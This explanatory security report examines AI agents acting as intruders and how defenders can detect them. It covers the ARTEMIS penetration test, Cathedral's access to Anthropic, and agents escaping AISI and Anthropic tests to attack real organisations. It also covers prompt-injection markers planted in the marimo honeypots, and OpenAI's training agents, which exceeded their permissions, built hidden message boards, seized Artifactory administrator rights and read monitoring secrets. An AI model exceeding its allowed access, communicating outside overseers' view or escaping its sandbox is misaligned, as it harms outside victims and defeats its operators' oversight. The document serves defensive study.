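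Models that attackers can run on their own hardware are nearly as capable as closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new networks with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest network. Kimi's weights are public, so no provider can monitor its use or ban an attacker's account.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

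Real networks contain old machines, odd configurations and other people's traffic, which simulations mostly lack. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents on a large research university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. The agents did penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Ten cybersecurity professionals tested the same networks for up to ten hours each.

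The researchers built ARTEMIS, an agent made up of an orchestrator, sub-agents and a separate module that checks their findings. Each finding earned points for technical complexity, plus one to eight points for severity. The best professional scored 111.4. ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 when it used a mixture of models, and 9 of its 11 findings were valid. With GPT-5 alone, it came seventh with 53.2, and about half of its findings were valid. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, compared with $59 for the mixture. The sample was too small for statistical tests.

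Other agents did much worse on the same network. OpenAI's Codex said it was finished in under 20 minutes. Incalmo, which succeeded 37 times out of 40 in the laboratory, stalled during reconnaissance and found nothing because its fixed task structure did not suit the network. This is a good reason to be careful with laboratory scores, although newer models need less of this structure.

ARTEMIS and the professionals followed much the same steps of scanning, picking a target, probing it and exploiting it. But ARTEMIS started a sub-agent on every promising result at once, with up to eight running in parallel. Simultaneous probes of unrelated machines from one address might therefore distinguish an agent from a professional, but a wide scan doesn't, because professionals scan widely too. After a success, the best professionals also used one machine to reach others, while ARTEMIS tended to report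 the flaw and move on. The study is therefore better evidence about finding weak points than about lateral movement.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that would show up in logs. It reported that default passwords had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. Working without a screen helped in other cases, such as when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load its page.

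This university required intrusion detection, endpoint software and central logging on its more sensitive systems. These defences flagged some actions that would normally have been blocked, but the IT staff knew about the test and let them through. The published results don't include the number of flags for each tester, which would have allowed a comparison of the noise made by the agents and the ten professionals on the same network. Stealth also didn't affect the scores, so neither the agents nor the professionals had a reason to limit their noise.

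### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its own AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws under set rules. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found ways into sales, human resources and IT systems.

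凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest account, in Chinese, relaying the *Washington Post*, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. The agents got in through flaws in third-party business software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chat messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral calls this a wake-up call because weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced companies.

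Anthropic confirmed the access but described it as limited. It said Cathedral had spent several days trying and failing to break Anthropic's own software before turning to the other vendors' tools. The exposed systems held business contacts and basic account records of some customers, but no model code, weights or conversations with Anthropic's models. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to a minimum.

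The two accounts are mostly compatible. The "under 12 hours" and the "several days" are consistent if Cathedral counted from when it turned to the outside tools. Both sides have an interest in their version, because Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's request. He judged that the researchers had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

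Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It then disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed their fixes. Unlike the university's defenders, Anthropic's did not let the agents continue. But "some" means that other activity went unnoticed, and neither side has said how long the agents had been inside when the first alert came. If the agents had already read the salary records, the alert limited the damage without preventing it.

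### What monitoring caught

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports more direct evidence from a two-week exercise on a copy of AISI's own cloud platform, which had the same detection systems as the original. Staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access and had them try to reach other people's data. One model succeeded through a chain of five steps, using less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

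A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, with a sensor on each machine and regular scans of the cloud environment, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic. AISI does not say what share of the activity was flagged, or whether that included the five-step chain. The behaviour that raised alerts was repetitive, which a baseline catches well. A short route taken once may produce much less activity for a baseline to detect.

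In July 2026, some agents in an AISI test with open internet access began to act against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, general security monitoring happened to detect data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The monitoring had detected only the unusual Tor traffic, not the attacks themselves.

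In the same month, Anthropic found that its models had similarly left their test environments and broken into real organisations. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that none of those organisations had detected the activity themselves. As far as is known, nobody had tuned these agents for stealth, so they probably went undetected more because of the victims' weak monitoring than because of their own skill.

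*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested an attack agent against a defending agent on simulated networks, with both agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. One network was a technology company of about 20 machines, which an unopposed attacker can compromise in a single session, according to *Synthetic APTs* (2026). In some set-ups the defending agent kept the attacker from capturing any flags, the hidden pieces of data that prove a success. This result is encouraging, but it is a poor measure of how visible the attacker was, because a defender can deny a flag by closing a security hole in advance as well as by spotting the intruder.

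### What a result without defenders means for a monitored company

| Test | Active defenders | Alerts counted | Stealth scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incalmo's 40 networks | None | No | No |
| Anthropic's Equifax imitation | None | No | No |
| The Last Ones | None | No | No |
| ARTEMIS | Staff watched but let flagged actions through | No figure published | No |
| Cathedral | Anthropic's normal monitoring | "Some" activity flagged | Not a scored test |
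| AISI's cloud platform | Same detection as the live system | Two systems compared, no rate | No |

A success in the first three rows shows that an agent can find a chain of weaknesses and follow it to the end if nobody interrupts. A company with the same weaknesses should assume that an agent can find them too, and fixing them helps however good its monitoring is. These successes don't show whether the agent would finish before someone stopped it, which depends heavily on the length of the chain.

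Suppose that each of *n* steps has a chance *q* of raising an alert on which someone acts in time, independently of the other steps. The agent then reaches the end with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

With a *q* of 2%, the agent has a 52% chance of completing the 32 steps of The Last Ones unnoticed. That chance falls to 19% at 5% and to 3% at 10%, so fairly weak detection would stop most long intrusions. For a chain of five steps like the one on AISI's platform, the agent still has a 77% chance at a *q* of 5%. Shortcuts such as a service account with excessive privileges therefore help an intruder both by providing access and by giving defenders fewer chances to notice.

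Real alerts are not independent. The basic system at AISI, for example, missed everything. For a company that relies on such a system, *q* is close to zero at every step, so the length of the chain makes no difference. Acting in time is also hard. Incalmo's slowest successful attack took 54 minutes, so an alert halfway through would leave defenders 27 minutes. AISI's staff reacted quickly and still needed about an hour.

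The existing tests do not show how quiet an agent could be if its operator wanted it to avoid detection. An agent with no reason to limit its scanning will scan everything, so defenders can infer little from its noise about an agent instructed to be careful. It is also unknown how much being careful would slow an agent down or how many more of its attacks would fail. A company can still measure its own detection and response by repeating AISI's exercise, which used less than £1,000 in tokens. Its security team can record which steps raised an alert, which system raised it, and how long it took before a person responded.

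## The marimo notebook intrusions and the use of stolen cloud keys

The cloud security company Sysdig recorded intruders' commands on the machines under attack in two intrusions in May 2026, so these cases show more of what a defender would see than the campaigns that Anthropic and Dream described. Both intruders got in through marimo, a program for notebooks, which are documents that data analysts open in a browser to work with Python code and its results. The server behind a notebook often holds keys to databases, cloud accounts and AI services because the analysts' code needs them.

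### The flaw and its first intruders

Marimo includes a terminal for typing commands to the server. In older versions, the terminal's connection skipped the login check that the program's other connections make, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it. A public warning about the flaw appeared on 8 April. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes honeypots (decoy machines that attract intruders) that the company set up with the flaw and fake cloud keys. The first intruder arrived 9 hours and 41 minutes after the warning, explored by hand, and stole the keys in less than three minutes.

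One later intruder spent hours trying to open a connection back to their own machine, gave up, and used a password from the notebook's settings to log in to a decoy database. Another used a stolen password to copy everything in a decoy data store. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, attributes neither intrusion to an AI agent. Intruders were therefore already moving from a notebook to other systems before any agent did. Clark also reports that Sysdig's existing rules, such as one for programs that read credential files, covered each stage without being written for this flaw.

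### 10 May: from a notebook to a database

The first intrusion that Sysdig attributes to an agent ended in an internal database. The times below come from *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026).

| Time (UTC) | Stage | Time since first connection |
|---|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The intruder connects to the notebook | 0 |
| 18:24:14 | Starts collecting credentials, including two cloud keys | 30 seconds |
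| About 18:38 | Leaves the notebook | 15 minutes |
| 19:26:31 | Makes the first cloud request with a stolen key | 63 minutes |
| 19:26:52 | Starts requesting a login key from the secrets store | 63 minutes |
| 19:30:30 | Logs in to the gateway | 67 minutes |
| 19:32:23 | Sends the last database query | 69 minutes |

The cloud keys belonged to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. To avoid leaving passwords in files, companies use a secrets store, a cloud service that keeps passwords and keys and releases them to any identity with permission to read them. Much as at Larkfield, each credential led to the next. The notebook's key had permission to read, from the store, the login key of a gateway, the machine through which staff reach servers that are closed to the internet. On the gateway, the intruder found a saved database password and used it to copy the database.

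The post says the whole attack took "under one hour", but its timeline runs to 69 minutes. It also says the stolen cloud keys were first used four minutes after the theft, while the timeline shows a gap of 62 minutes. The four minutes fit the later gap between the first cloud request and the gateway login. A control that takes half an hour to work would be effective if the keys were first used after 62 minutes, but useless if they were used after four.

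The intruder requested the login key 12 times in 22 seconds, from 11 network addresses. It sent the requests through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' programs at many locations worldwide, so each request could leave from a different location.

### Did a language model choose the steps?

Clark's argument rests on the 113 seconds that the intruder spent on the gateway.

| What Sysdig recorded | Why it suggests a model | What else could explain it |
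|---|---|---|
| The intruder copied tables typical of AI workflow software, though nothing on the gateway named the application | A model guessed from general knowledge | The intruder had listed the database's tables eight seconds before copying the first one |
| A note in Chinese among the commands: "See what else we can do" | A model wrote down its plan | Someone left a note in a script written beforehand |
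| Dividers between results, limits on their length, hidden error messages | A model can read only so much text at once | A careful programmer, or a script that a model wrote in advance |
| The intruder used a password from one file in the next requests | A model read the result and acted on it | A script that searches known files for passwords |

Clark concedes that scripts can have some of these features and bases the argument on their combination. But the features are not independent. Someone who asked a chatbot for a script the day before would probably get the notes, the dividers and the length limits together. The best evidence that choices were made during the attack is the selection of tables and the reuse of output from earlier commands, but even that doesn't rule out a well-written script.

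The pace of the commands is weaker evidence that a model issued them. Clark describes commands arriving less than a second apart from six addresses, which no person could manage. But the printed times of the last five command blocks are 8 to 22 seconds apart, which fits either a model that reads and replies or a person pasting in prepared text. The six addresses show only that the intruder used Cloudflare, since a person using Cloudflare could also appear at several addresses.

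A model probably wrote the commands and probably chose at least some of them in response to earlier results. It is less clear that the model ran the intrusion alone. Morin (2026), in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, also for Sysdig, says that a person's decisions leave gaps in the timeline but an agent does not pause, and that this attack had "no hesitation between steps". However, 48 minutes passed between the end of the notebook session and the first cloud request. A person may have looked through the stolen keys in that time, or the keys may have waited in a queue.

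### 29 May: from a container to the host and the cluster

Earlier agents had used marimo to reach cloud accounts, but the second intruder targeted the computer marimo was running on, known as the host. A container is a package in which a program runs separately from other programs on the host while sharing the core of the host's operating system. Google Cloud describes container escape as an attempt by a process to break out of this isolation and interact with the host or other containers.

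*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) reports that the intruder first checked for every common way out of the notebook's container in a single pass. One relied on a flaw in the operating system's core that could not be exploited on this host. Another worked because the container already had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that starts containers. Through that channel, the intruder started new containers with full access to the host's disk and read the host's password file and a private login key.

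The notebook also ran under Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can give each workload a token, a credential that identifies its service account to the cluster. The intruder read the token from the container and used it to list and copy the secrets stored in the notebook's section of the cluster, including database passwords, AWS keys and a key to OpenAI's models. The service account had permission to read all of these secrets, so the intruder didn't need to exploit another flaw.

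The evidence that a model was involved is better here. Sysdig had hidden an instruction in an error message, and the intruder's software followed it and sent a request to the address it named. A script with fixed steps would ignore such text, and a person would probably skip over it. A crude program that visits every address it finds might also have sent the request, but an agent is more likely because the intruder also changed methods after failed attempts. The other signs are weaker. The software repeated a second, invisible instruction, which shows that a program handled the raw text but not that a model understood it. It also tested its method of delivering code with harmless text before using it, but a careful programmer's tool might do the same.

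### Speed does not identify an agent

In September, Sysdig described an intrusion through the same flaw in which a person got from the notebook to a gateway in eight seconds. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the intruder had spent about four hours building and testing the tools so that one command could run the whole chain. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports more than 850 typed commands over nine hours. The suspected agent of 10 May took 67 minutes to reach the same point.

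Simple scripts can test stolen cloud keys as fast as AI agents can. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that tried decoy AWS keys on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AWS observed what it identified as an AI agent testing decoy credentials, also within ten seconds. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) that none of the defences that stop the fastest attacks needs AI, which seems right for stolen keys.

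The September intruder differed from the agents in one way. Sysdig had planted an instruction in the container telling any model that read a certain file to repeat a hidden marker. According to Mascellino, every AI-driven intruder that Sysdig had profiled on this flaw repeated the marker, but this person opened the file twice and never did. If "every" includes the intruder of 10 May, the case that a model was involved in that intrusion is stronger than the original post made it. But a company that relied on the marker would have missed the September attack, which was the faster one.

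### Victims or decoys

The April systems were honeypots, as Sysdig said at the time. Neither post on the May intrusions says what the systems were. The 29 May systems were almost certainly decoys, because Sysdig had planted instructions in them. The 10 May systems probably were too. Sysdig had the commands from the notebook and the gateway as well as the cloud requests, which would be unusual for a real victim. Both sets of systems also had a user called "deploy" and a database account called "app", though those names are common and prove little by themselves. Morin's phrase "victim's environment" apparently refers to the three-minute theft in April, when the victim was a honeypot.

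The intruders presumably believed the systems were genuine, so their behaviour is still real evidence, but the permissions are not. If Sysdig decided that the notebook's key could open the gateway, we can't tell from this case how often real companies make that mistake. A honeypot also has no staff who might have noticed the intrusion.

Real companies have since lost credentials in similar attacks. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine AI developer tool providers that disclosed incidents in October, and linked a series of agentic attacks on such platforms to the large-scale theft of access to AI models. Three weeks later, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth" in successful agentic attacks on cloud systems and described the attacks as noisy.

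### Counting by address and by credential

Many companies limit how many requests one network address may make, or block addresses known to be hostile. On 10 May, 12 requests came from 11 addresses, and no address made more than two, which is too few to exceed any usable limit. A blocklist would have helped little more, because legitimate customers also use Cloudflare's addresses. The attack on the notebook came from a single address in Indonesia, but a company could have blocklisted it only if someone had already reported it. For 29 May, Clark rates the intruder's addresses as only moderately useful and recommends searching for the intruder's behaviour.

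Suppose Larkfield's analysts run a notebook that reads booking data from the cloud. Its key is called "notebook". One night the cloud audit log contains these eight lines:

| Time | Address | Credential | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | A | notebook | Ask which account this key belongs to |
| 02:10:09 | B | backup | Write to the backup store |
| 02:10:15 | C | notebook | List all secrets |
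| 02:10:21 | D | notebook | Read the gateway's login key |
| 02:10:23 | D | website | Read an image |
| 02:10:24 | E | notebook | Read the gateway's login key |
| 02:10:31 | B | backup | Write to the backup store |
| 02:10:33 | F | notebook | Read the gateway's login key |

Grouped by address, the lines look harmless:

| Address | Requests | Credentials used |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | notebook |
| B | 2 | backup |
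| C | 1 | notebook |
| D | 2 | notebook, website |
| E | 1 | notebook |
| F | 1 | notebook |

The busiest addresses are B, which is used only for backups, and D, which the intruder shares with Larkfield's website. A limit of three requests a minute would flag nothing. Blocking D would break the website and stop one of the intruder's five requests.

Grouped by credential, the same lines look like this:

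| Credential | Requests | Addresses | Sequence | Past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notebook | 5 | 5 | Identify account, list secrets, read login key three times | Reads booking data from one address |
| backup | 2 | 1 | Write twice | The same |
| website | 1 | 1 | Read an image | The same |

The notebook's key has appeared at five addresses in 29 seconds, after a month at one. The sequence of requests is stronger evidence of an intruder. The notebook's code is written for a particular account and particular data, so it has no need to look up its own identity or list the available secrets. An intruder with a stolen key, whether a person, a script or an agent, usually does. Spreading the requests over more addresses doesn't hide this sequence when requests are grouped by key, and it makes the jump in addresses larger.

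Grouping by credential works best for software with a fixed job. A notebook is harder to monitor than a backup program because analysts try new things, and an analyst who lists the secrets to find a forgotten password would also raise an alert. If several workloads share a key, the baseline combines their activity and becomes less precise. Temporary cloud credentials also change every few hours, so the grouping has to use the role or workload behind them, which stays the same.

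An intruder can also change credentials. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an earlier attack on AWS. The intruders compromised 19 cloud identities, according to *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026), and changed their address with each request, according to *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Grouping activity by one credential would have shown only part of that attack. The newsletter tl;dr sec advises following an alert to every related identity, credential, session and policy. On 10 May, defenders following this advice would have connected the cloud audit log's record of the login key being read with a gateway login four minutes later, and then with the database's own log.

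### Controls on workload credentials

Updating marimo to version 0.23.0 removes the flaw that let the intruders in. US federal agencies had to fix it by 7 May, three days before the first case involving an AI agent. The controls below limit what an intruder can do with a workload's credentials after getting in through this flaw or any other.

Temporary cloud credentials expire, often within hours, while a long-lived key works until someone revokes it. The workload fetches each new credential from a service reachable only from its own machine. On 10 May, a 30-minute credential would have expired before its first use, even if the cloud had issued it just as the notebook session ended. But a short lifetime doesn't stop the script that hrbrmstr watched, which needed ten seconds, or an intruder who still controls the workload and can fetch the next credential. Short lifetimes mainly help when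 thieves store stolen keys, sell them or pass them from one tool to another.

A company can also bind a credential to a network or machine. In the large clouds, an administrator can add a condition to a permission so that it works only for requests from the company's own network. The secrets store would then have refused all 12 requests from Cloudflare, even if the key had just been issued. The condition has to allow every legitimate route, including those used by engineers at home and the cloud's own services, or it will block people and systems that need access. It also would not have stopped the second intruder, who used the Kubernetes token from inside the container where it belonged. Kubernetes can bind a token to one running workload, so that the token stops working when the workload is deleted, but that doesn't help while the intruder is using the workload.

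Narrow roles limit what an intruder can do, regardless of its speed or location. Mascellino reports Sysdig's advice that a notebook's credentials should not be able to read a gateway's login key. That change would have stopped the 10 May attack at the secrets store, unless the second stolen key had the same permission. For Kubernetes, Clark recommends withholding the token from workloads that don't need it and preventing any single workload from listing and reading the secrets around it. No application container should have access to Docker's control channel, because that access gives full control of the host. Some of Amazon's own defaults have been too broad. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) reports that researchers at Zenity Labs tricked one AI agent on an Amazon platform into revealing its temporary credentials. The agent's default role then let them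 read, change or delete every other agent in the same account and region.

Narrow roles take work to maintain because unused rights pile up, as they did in Larkfield's pipeline account. A company with little time could start with the secrets that give access to other systems, such as login keys and database passwords, and check which workloads can read each one.

The last control is an alert when an identity reads a secret for the first time or from a new network. It requires only a list of past combinations of secret, identity and network. These alerts should be rare. A company with 300 secrets, each read by a new identity or from a new network twice a year, would get 600 alerts a year, or fewer than two a day. Most will come from planned changes, which staff can check against the record of new installations.

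On 10 May, an alert at the first request for the login key would have given defenders 3 minutes and 38 seconds before the intruder logged in to the gateway. Someone already at a screen might have disabled the login key in that time. Revoking only the cloud key would have been too late, because the intruder had already used it to get the login key. In the September attack, the intruder logged in to the gateway four seconds after retrieving the stolen cloud key, so only an automatic refusal could have helped. For the few secrets that open many other systems, it may be worth having the store refuse a first read from an unfamiliar network until a person approves it, even if that sometimes delays a legitimate repair.

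## Two months of growing access to OpenAI's package server

AI agents at OpenAI took about two months in 2026 to go from leaving a file on an internal server to controlling it, whereas the suspected agent that entered through marimo on 10 May finished in little more than an hour. The agents were OpenAI's own models in training and evaluation, with no outside attacker involved, and many were stuck on tasks they could not complete as set. This is the best-documented case of privilege creep by AI agents, because OpenAI ran both the agents and the server and could compare the agents' written reasoning with the server's logs.

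The server ran Artifactory, a commercial product that stores software packages. OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. An agent that needed a package requested it from Artifactory, which fetched it from the internet if necessary. Many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential.

### From one file to the whole server

Agents first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. On 8 May, an agent needed documents on Google Drive to fill in a spreadsheet but had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began to add their own, and the server became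 what OpenAI calls a message board. Although OpenAI also calls the shared credential a "reader" credential, it allowed all of this without a software flaw.

On 26 May, agents got Artifactory to send requests to outside addresses on their behalf, partly by using information from the message board. This technique, server-side request forgery, gave them indirect internet access. On 12 June they used it to reach one of Artifactory's own internal interfaces. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that OpenAI had started training a more persistent model on 11 June and that this model could also read the messages earlier models had left.

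The largest increase in access came on 26 June, when agents in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models exploit software flaws, found a previously unknown flaw in an old Artifactory function for renewing credentials. The flaw let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. They then installed add-ons that could run commands on the server, and the first confirmed use of one was on 29 June. Late on 4 July, the volume of their activity made the server unavailable.

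The term "privilege creep" fits the seven weeks from 8 May better than the evening of 26 June, when the agents went from an ordinary account to full control. A simple rule that raises an alert for every new administrator on the server would have been enough to detect that last step.

### Hugging Face accounts from 13 May

Some sandboxes had limited web access through a separate OpenAI service. On 13 May, an agent used this access to look for a missing file on Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. It logged in with a user's token that it had found exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a small program on Hugging Face that relayed their web requests.

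An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that the early activity went further. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports evidence that agents took over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing for ways in, but found no sign that they succeeded. OpenAI replied that its report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but that report describes only a search for a file on that day and dates the first confirmed file written to an outside platform to 26 May.

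Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing in May could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July. This is plausible only if the discovery would have led OpenAI to examine its agents' other routes to the internet, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI found a direct link between the two events. Outsiders also discovered activity at RubyGems, a public store of software packages. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reports that agents flooded it with 2,000 packages in May and tried to steal keys. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI staff learned their own agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

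### The signals and the people who could see them

| Date | Signal | Who could see it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Notes among the software packages | Artifactory's administrators | No known response |
| 13 May | Strangers' tokens in use from OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face, and OpenAI through its web service | No known response at the time |
| Late May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team, which noticed both | The agents kept their access |
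| 27 June | Alert for a port sweep, a quick check of many machines for open services | On-call security staff | They investigated and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Server outage, then an alert | Incident responders | They took the server offline |

The early steps resembled normal use. Agents were allowed to send requests to Artifactory, which was designed to fetch files from the internet. OpenAI's controls blocked direct connections from the sandboxes, but the agents used a connection that OpenAI had allowed. The shared credential made their activity harder to distinguish, because any baseline for that credential would have combined activity from many sandboxes.

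This explains the silence in early May but not what happened later. On 27 June, the on-call staff correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. ExploitGym agents are meant to attack software, so a port sweep may have seemed like part of the test. The agents had taken control of the server the evening before, but more than a day would pass before their first confirmed command through an add-on. Stopping the run would have interrupted them before that, though someone would also have had to find and delete the two administrator accounts.

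By late June, the weakness was less in detection than in escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with the authority to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board, although one team had seen it in late May and the on-call staff had identified it eight days before the response began. Some warnings did reach executives. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had emailed them about inadequate security months earlier. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time.

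### The repair and the return

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and the add-ons, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new sandboxes and blocked the functions the agents had exploited. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed that day. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

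The cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached a public website through Artifactory again. That afternoon they set up a new message board that stored messages in folder names. The board used a part of Artifactory that required no login, so revoking the old credential did not affect it.

The repair had removed a credential and a flaw, but the agents could still contact the server, and the server could still contact the internet. The rebuild had also incidentally erased the old messages, but the agents needed them less by then. Their model had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. A company that removes an outside intruder has a similar problem, because the intruder still remembers how the network is laid out.

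The agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory again on 13 July through another flaw. On 19 July, different agents found a signing key left over from that attack and used it to gain the same rights. They also took over the machine running the server and then the surrounding cluster. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They read the secrets after an alert about unusual identity requests came at 12:03 that day and before responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37.

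### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. It says it now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even through another service, and is adding network controls that a compromised workload cannot alter. It is also setting a common standard for monitoring identity, network and administrative activity across its research systems.

The new escalation rules address the mistake of 27 June more directly. They specify who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the evaluation continued by default. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdowns for when nobody answers.

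Many of these alerts will come from software that reads the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the July break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight and doesn't say whether the software would have flagged the notes in May. Most companies will never see an outside intruder's reasoning, so the rule about pausing is easier for them to copy.

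### Measuring what an account can reach

The same report warns that agents combine flaws, credentials and permissions into routes that people miss when they check each weakness separately. It adds that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. A company can look for such routes by measuring an account's reach, which is everything the account could access by using each permission to obtain the next.

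This requires a graph whose points are accounts, groups, roles, machines and data stores. An arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use, read or control the second. For example, an arrow might run from an account to a group it belongs to, or from a machine to an account whose password is stored on it. BloodHound, a free tool popular with security testers, draws such a graph for Active Directory.

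To find an account's reach, a program starts at the account and follows every arrow that leaves it. It then follows the arrows from each point it has just found, and stops when it finds nothing new. Let *R*(*a*, *t*) be the set of points that account *a* can reach on day *t*, and let *C* be the set of systems that the company considers critical. The growth in reach over the past *w* days is

*g*(*a*, *t*) = the number of systems in *C* that are in *R*(*a*, *t*) but not in *R*(*a*, *t* − *w*).

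The company raises an alert when *g* passes a threshold, such as five systems in 90 days. A long window matters because an account that gains one critical system a week never gains more than one on any day, but gains 12 in 90 days. With 10,000 accounts and 200,000 arrows, the program follows at most two billion arrows, which should take an ordinary server minutes.

### Four approved changes at Larkfield

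Larkfield has a service account called "reports" that compiles usage figures each week. The company keeps its customers' bookings in 40 critical databases. Over two months, four engineers each make one small, approved change.

| Date | Change | Reason | Points "reports" can reach | Critical systems among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None yet | | 1 (its own report store) | 0 |
| 3 March | "reports" may start jobs on the scheduler | To run on time each week | 2 | 0 |
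| 17 March | The scheduler may run any job on a test machine | To test software overnight | 3 | 0 |
| 8 April | The test machine may use a role called "updater" | To rehearse updates | 4 | 0 |
| 29 April | "updater" joins the "maintenance" group | To repair one database | 45 | 40 |

The maintenance group has been able to log in to all 40 databases for years. Once "updater" joins the group, an intruder who steals the key to "reports" can go through the scheduler, the test machine, the role and the group to reach every customer's bookings.

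An alert on individual grants would probably have missed this, because each change added one permission and only the first concerned "reports". Someone who reviewed that account on 30 April would have found one harmless change in two months. Reach didn't grow after any of the first three changes, then grew by 40 after the fourth. The order of the changes doesn't matter, because whichever comes last completes the chain and triggers the alert on growth in reach.

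If 12 other service accounts can also start jobs on the scheduler, the fourth change creates 13 × 40 = 520 new account-database pairs. The monitoring software should raise one alert for the change, not 520, and show the whole chain. Larkfield can then break the chain by removing the link it needs least, probably by taking "updater" out of the group once the repair is finished. Better still, Larkfield could run the calculation before anyone approves a change. The last reviewer would then have seen that a request to repair one database would give 13 service accounts access to 40.

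### Where the method fails

A permission graph contains only the permissions the company has recorded, so it would have missed the flaw that gave agents control of Artifactory on 26 June. Such flaws are not rare. Willison (2026) noted in July that the release notes for one Artifactory update listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. The graph does sometimes show a flaw's consequences. A daily recount that included Artifactory's own list of users would have found two new administrators by 27 June. Part of the route on 19 July should also have been visible beforehand, since according to the talk Willison summarised, agents took over the cluster by exploiting service accounts that had too many permissions.

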